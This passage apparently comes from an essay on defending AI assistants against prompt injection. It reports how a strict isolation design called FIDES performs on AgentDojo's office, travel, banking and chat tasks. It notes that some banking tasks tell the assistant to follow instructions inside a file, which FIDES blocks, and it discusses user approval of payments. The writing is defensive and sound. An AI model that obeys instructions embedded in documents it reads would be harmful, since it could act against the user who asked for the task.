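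Some evidence suggests that strict designs could complete more tasks than they do now. Costa and colleagues found that the planning model had to see the data before choosing its next step in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. In the rest, the assistant could in principle finish the task while keeping outside text away from the planning model. FIDES completed only 59% of the office tasks with GPT-4o, so much of the shortfall there probably came from the model's mistakes in using the system. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and newer models may improve it further.

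They are less likely to help with banking and chat, where the planning model needed to see the data in more than 40% of tasks. Many of the banking tasks asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES was designed to block those. A user could open the bill, check the amount and the recipient, and then tell the assistant to pay it. This would take perhaps a minute, whereas isolating Google's map from the rest of a page added less than half a second. But someone paying an occasional bill might accept the delay, and people are more likely to read approval requests when they get only a few.
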